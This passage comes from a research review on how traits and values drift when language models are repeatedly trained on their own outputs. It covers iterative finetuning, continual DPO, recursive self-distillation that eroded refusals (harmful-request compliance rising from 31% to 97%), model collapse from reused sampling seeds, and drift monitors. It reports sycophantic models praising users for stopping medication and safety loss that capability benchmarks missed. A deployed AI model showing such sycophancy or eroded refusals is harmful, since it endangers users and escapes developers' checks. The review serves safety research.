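| 2 | 20% ± 1.8 | 20% ± 10.2 | 69% | 23% |
| 3 | 20% ± 2.2 | 20% ± 12.4 | 87% | 25% |
| 10 | 20% ± 4.0 | 20% ± 21.4 | over 99.9% | 39% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, and the filter columns leave out sampling noise. The last column is probably the most worrying for developers. A judge with a slight preference changes the share by less than two points in the first round, which most tests would miss, but almost doubles it over ten rounds.

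If the rounds continue without a filter, chance alone will also eventually push a value into every answer or into none, and after that its share can no longer change. The probability that it ends up in every answer equals its starting share, so a value that starts in 20% of answers would end up in all of them in one chain of models out of five.

### Seven traits over repeated finetuning

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether real models amplify a trait when they train on their own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave each model one of seven traits: a mystical tone they call bliss, bad advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, a low opinion of humanity, or pessimism about Nvidia's stock.

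In each experiment, a model was first trained on a small seed dataset that taught the trait. This seeded model then answered open questions about everyday dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on those answers. Each copy then wrote the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's score.

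In SFT on chats, traits mostly stayed constant or faded. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, the bliss score hardly changed, and in some runs the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. Traits grew stronger mainly when the datasets were very small. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed dataset had 24 examples and each later round had 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round.

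The researchers also trained models on documents that earlier models had written, and found amplification in 12 of 270 trials. In the examples they describe for Qwen3-32B, amplification appeared with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Chance could explain many of these cases. In the simple model above, a share that starts at 20% has a standard deviation of 14 points after four rounds of 30 examples, close to the threshold of 15. This comparison is rough because a judge's score is not a share.

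Attempts to repeat the SFT cases of amplification support this reading. When the researchers kept the seeded model but changed the random seeds in later rounds, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait. When they also retrained the seeded model, only one of 170 did. The second figure makes amplification look somewhat more fragile than it is, because the retrained model often had almost none of the trait to begin with. Hopelessness persisted more than the other traits, growing again in 20 of its 30 reruns that kept the seeded model.

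In most cases where a trait was amplified, the text became less coherent as the trait grew. The superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and the hopeless one repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since a developer would notice the nonsense and users would avoid it. Sycophancy is an exception, because some amplified models remained superficially fluent while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. These models could do harm before anyone noticed a fault in the writing.

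Earlier work had suggested that amplification was more likely. Wang and colleagues found that a political bias grew when GPT-2 repeatedly trained on its own political documents. Ren and colleagues proved, in a Bayesian model of repeated learning, that biases in a model's prior grow over the rounds. The findings may be compatible, because a planted trait runs against the original model's prior, and each restart from that model weakens the trait. A bias that the original model already has would not be weakened this way.

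### Amplification under continual DPO

DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues paired an answer from the latest model, as the preferred answer, with one from the original model, as the rejected answer. This represents users who always like the newest model best. They trained each round from the previous round's weights, as a company does when it keeps updating a deployed model with fresh feedback.

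Under these conditions, superstitious optimism and bliss reliably grew in Qwen3-4B across a wide range of settings. The dim view of humanity grew moderately, and bad advice hardly grew at all. The models usually stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. Amplification also occurred when the rejected answers came from a model two rounds back instead of the original model.

When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception was the combination of a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth stopped after the second round. The researchers suggest that companies limit how many preference rounds they run on top of one another, and watch for traits that people tend to reward, such as flattery and exaggerated positivity.

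This experiment's most important assumption is that the newest answers win every comparison. Real users would presumably object to a mystical chatbot at some point, so the experiment shows what consistent pressure can do, but not how consistent the pressure from real feedback is. All of these experiments also used small datasets and single questions, and most changed only a small LoRA add-on.

### Progressive misalignment

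Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a model became less safe under recursive self-distillation, even though it began with safe answers and received a harmless cue. This method repeats context distillation with a short cue as the instruction. The model given the cue is the teacher, and after each update the student becomes the new teacher.

The training set contained 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The researchers then measured compliance on 440 other harmful requests. In the off-policy version, in which the teacher writes the answers, compliance with the cue "Excellent" rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. "I like Owls" also caused large increases. When the student wrote the answers, compliance with "Excellent" still reached between 47% and 57%.

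When the researchers added the cues to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell, so the cues did not act as jailbreaks. Training with a control cue, "Do not help with my request", left the models about as safe as before or safer. The choice of cue therefore matters, but reading a cue is not enough to predict its effect.

In a more realistic version, another model played a user with an enthusiastic or a practical personality, under instructions to accept refusals and never press for an answer. Compliance in Qwen3 14B still rose from 31% to as much as 64% when the teacher wrote the answers, and to as much as 55% when the student did. In the second case, the simulated user praised every answer it received. At first these were refusals, but it would also have praised harmful answers once they appeared, so part of the later increase may come from direct encouragement.

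In preliminary tests, self-distillation on randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. The researchers mention this result only briefly, and they found that harmless prompts chosen to cause misalignment could do so. Adding random harmless prompts to harmful ones did not reliably protect the model. With 15 harmless and 5 harmful prompts, compliance in Qwen3 14B rose to 72% in the off-policy version but fell to 14% in the on-policy version.

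The researchers think the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training has its effect, and that each round adds to the change. This is plausible because the change per update could be small. Qwen3 14B went from 31% to 97% compliance after six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 updates, which requires each update to raise the odds of compliance by an average of only 3.6%.

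The effect grew with model size, from a slight improvement in safety at 0.6 billion parameters to a 64-point rise in misalignment at 32 billion. The misaligned models did as well as before on tests of mathematics and instruction following, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. However, the headline figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest combined misalignment on held-out questions, after excluding those that wrote too much nonsense. If training continued for long enough, the models broke down and did things like repeat the feedback.

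### Whether carried-over weights explain the difference

Most models in the first study started each round afresh and rarely amplified anything, while those in the second kept their weights and changed drastically. The obvious explanation is that drift needs carried-over weights. To examine it, let u_k be the distance between the model after round k and the original model on some trait, and let d_k be the change that training produces in round k. Then

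u_k = d_k, if each round restarts from the original model

u_k = u_{k−1} + d_k, if the weights carry over

When a model only imitates its own unfiltered answers, carrying its weights over between rounds should preserve a trait without strengthening it. A model that keeps its weights already writes the answers it trains on, so d_k averages zero. A model that restarts has to learn the whole trait again from the data. If it recovers 90% of the trait each time, about a third remains after ten rounds. For the trait to grow, something else must push it in the same direction every round.

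| Training | Weights | Steady push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on own answers | Restarted | None | Mostly constant or fading |
| SFT on own answers | Carried over | None | Much the same for hopelessness |
| Own documents | Restarted | None | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Own documents | Carried over | None | No growth in the one model tested |
| DPO, newest answers preferred | Restarted | Yes | Little growth |
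| DPO, newest answers preferred | Carried over | Yes | Reliable growth |
| Self-distillation with "Excellent", teacher frozen | Carried over | Fades once the student matches the teacher | No rise in compliance |
| Self-distillation with "Excellent", teacher updated | Carried over | Yes | 31% to 97% compliance |

The DPO results are the best evidence that carried-over weights matter, because the researchers changed only the starting weights. The SFT and document results show that carrying the weights over is not enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' frozen-teacher experiment supports this. They kept the original model as the teacher, and the student carried over its weights but did not become less safe. Ordinary SFT on the original safe answers did not make it less safe either.

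So carried-over weights explain part of the difference between the two studies, and the steady push from the cue explains another part. The studies also differ in other ways. Roe and colleagues planted new traits and used questions about everyday problems, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues weakened existing refusals, trained on harmful requests, and changed all of the model's weights. To isolate the effect of carried-over weights in self-distillation, researchers could restart the student from the original model each round while still using the latest model as the teacher.

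Such a restart might not stop the drift completely. Suppose that the cue adds c to the teacher's distance each round and that the restarted student learns a fraction λ of the total. Then u_k = λ(u_{k−1} + c), which levels off at

u = cλ / (1 − λ)

Drift levels off at c if the student covers half the distance each time, and at 9c if it covers 90%. Restarting therefore limits drift, but the limit is high if each round of training is thorough.

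### Model collapse and replayed sampling noise

Research on repeated training began with model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that theory attributes this loss to two kinds of error. A finite sample misrepresents the model that wrote it, and the next model does not fit the sample perfectly.

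Rare content disappears first because a sample can miss it by chance, and a model that learned its views only from that sample could not pass it on. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, found that keeping real data in the training set can prevent model collapse.

Outside data can also limit the effect of selection, but does not eliminate it. Suppose half of each training set comes from a fixed human source in which 20% of answers show a value. The other half comes from the latest model, through a filter that triples the odds that an answer shows the value. If each model imitates its training data perfectly, the share of answers showing the value settles at 46%. Without the human half, it would approach 100%.

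Liu and Han found that some rapid collapse comes from a setting in the software that generates the text. A language model gives each possible next token v a probability p_v. The program vLLM, which many developers use to run models, chooses among them by drawing a random number q_v for each token and picking the token with the largest

p_v / q_v

A seed fixes the random numbers so that researchers can repeat an experiment. If they use one seed for a whole batch, every answer in the batch uses the same random numbers at the same positions. Tokens that happen to get small values of q_v are then chosen in many unrelated texts. Training makes these tokens more likely, and if the next round uses the same seed, they are chosen again by a larger margin.

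In each round, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on 2,100 texts written by the previous round's model. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

| Seed | Variety at the start | Variety after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole batch, repeated each round | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| One seed for the whole batch, changed each round | 0.98 | 0.96 |
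| A separate seed for each request, repeated each round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate seed for each request, changed each round | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the combination of a shared seed and repetition caused the rapid loss. The habit also became part of the model's weights. After three rounds with the repeated seed, 46% of new text generated with separate seeds still opened with the phrase that had taken over. Seven models from five families showed the same rapid loss, but not at a temperature of 0.7. The data released with one published study of collapse contained similar repetition, so some earlier results may partly reflect a repeated seed.

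Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds while their variety scores remained high. Liu and Han measured wording, not values, but their result bears on whether restarting from the original weights is a safeguard. Every round began from those weights, yet the effect still built up through the text alone. An influence repeated each round can therefore strengthen a pattern even when no trained weights carry over. Giving each request its own seed removes one such influence with almost no extra work.

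### The lock-in hypothesis

Human data helps only if people's views stay independent of the models. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues proposed the lock-in hypothesis, that this independence may weaken. As Roe and colleagues summarise it, models learn beliefs from their training data, the people who talk to them adopt some of those beliefs, and what these people then write becomes training data for later models.

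A small calculation shows what such a loop could do. Let h be the share of people who hold a view and m the share of a model's answers that express it. In each round people move a fraction a of the way towards the model, and the model moves a fraction b of the way towards people:

h′ = h + a(m − h)

m′ = m + b(h − m)

The gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b each round, and both approach

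(bh + am) / (a + b)

If 20% of people hold the view and 60% of the model's answers express it at the start, and the model adapts ten times as fast as people do, both end at about 24%. In this version, the loop brings people and the model into agreement without making either more extreme. A developer who then compares the model with public opinion will find no difference, even though the model helped shape that opinion. If a filter or a company's preferences also pushed the model in one direction, people would move in that direction too.

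Qiu and colleagues supported the hypothesis with a study of past changes of model and a simulation in which models learned from text in their prompts. A simulation can show that the loop is possible, but the loop's strength depends on how much people actually adopt from models and how much of their later writing enters training. The continual DPO experiment tests only one part of the loop, because it assumes users prefer the newest model and does not measure whether their preferences changed.

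### Proposed safeguards

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose to monitor drift while a model repeatedly improves its work. Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one in four ways, each scored as a difference, and adds the results with weights learned from a small calibration set:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution of answers

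The process stops if the index rises above a threshold, which came to 0.44. It also stops if the answers break every rule in an explicit set, if quality is likely to fall back, or if the answers stop improving. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. Quality rose by 18% in coding, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness, and the average index in each area stayed between 0.32 and 0.36.

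These results are weak evidence that the method prevents value drift. In each cycle the researchers gave the model a new prompt with feedback on its last answer, and they do not describe any retraining, so the experiment could not show the accumulation that occurred in the DPO and self-distillation studies. They assume that drift would have been substantially higher without the safeguards, but they ran no comparison without them, so nobody can tell from these data whether the safeguards made any difference. They also give two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

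The index also measures features of text that are only loosely connected to values. Suppose a model used to tell the food technician to report the missed checks because people will eat the food, and now gives the inspector's visit as the reason. Most of the words would stay the same, so the index would probably remain low. But it would rise if the model kept its old reason and put it in a bulleted list. On the truthfulness tasks, the separate rule checks found 170 violations, over half of them invented facts, while the average index was well below its threshold. Explicit checks for particular failures therefore look more useful than the index, as long as developers know which failures to check for.

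The other studies support more specific measures. Restarting from a fixed checkpoint has the best experimental support, although only for DPO and a few traits in one small model. But the developer must then teach the new model everything useful its predecessors learned. Testing refusals directly would have detected the progressive misalignment that mathematics tests missed.

For values in general, developers could ask every model in the series the same questions, as Bhatia and colleagues did for every checkpoint, and keep those questions out of the training data. They should compare each model with both the original and its immediate predecessor. If the share of answers expressing a value starts at 20% and rises by two points per round, detecting one round's change at two standard errors takes about 3,200 independent answers from each model, while detecting the 20-point change after ten rounds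 takes about 40.
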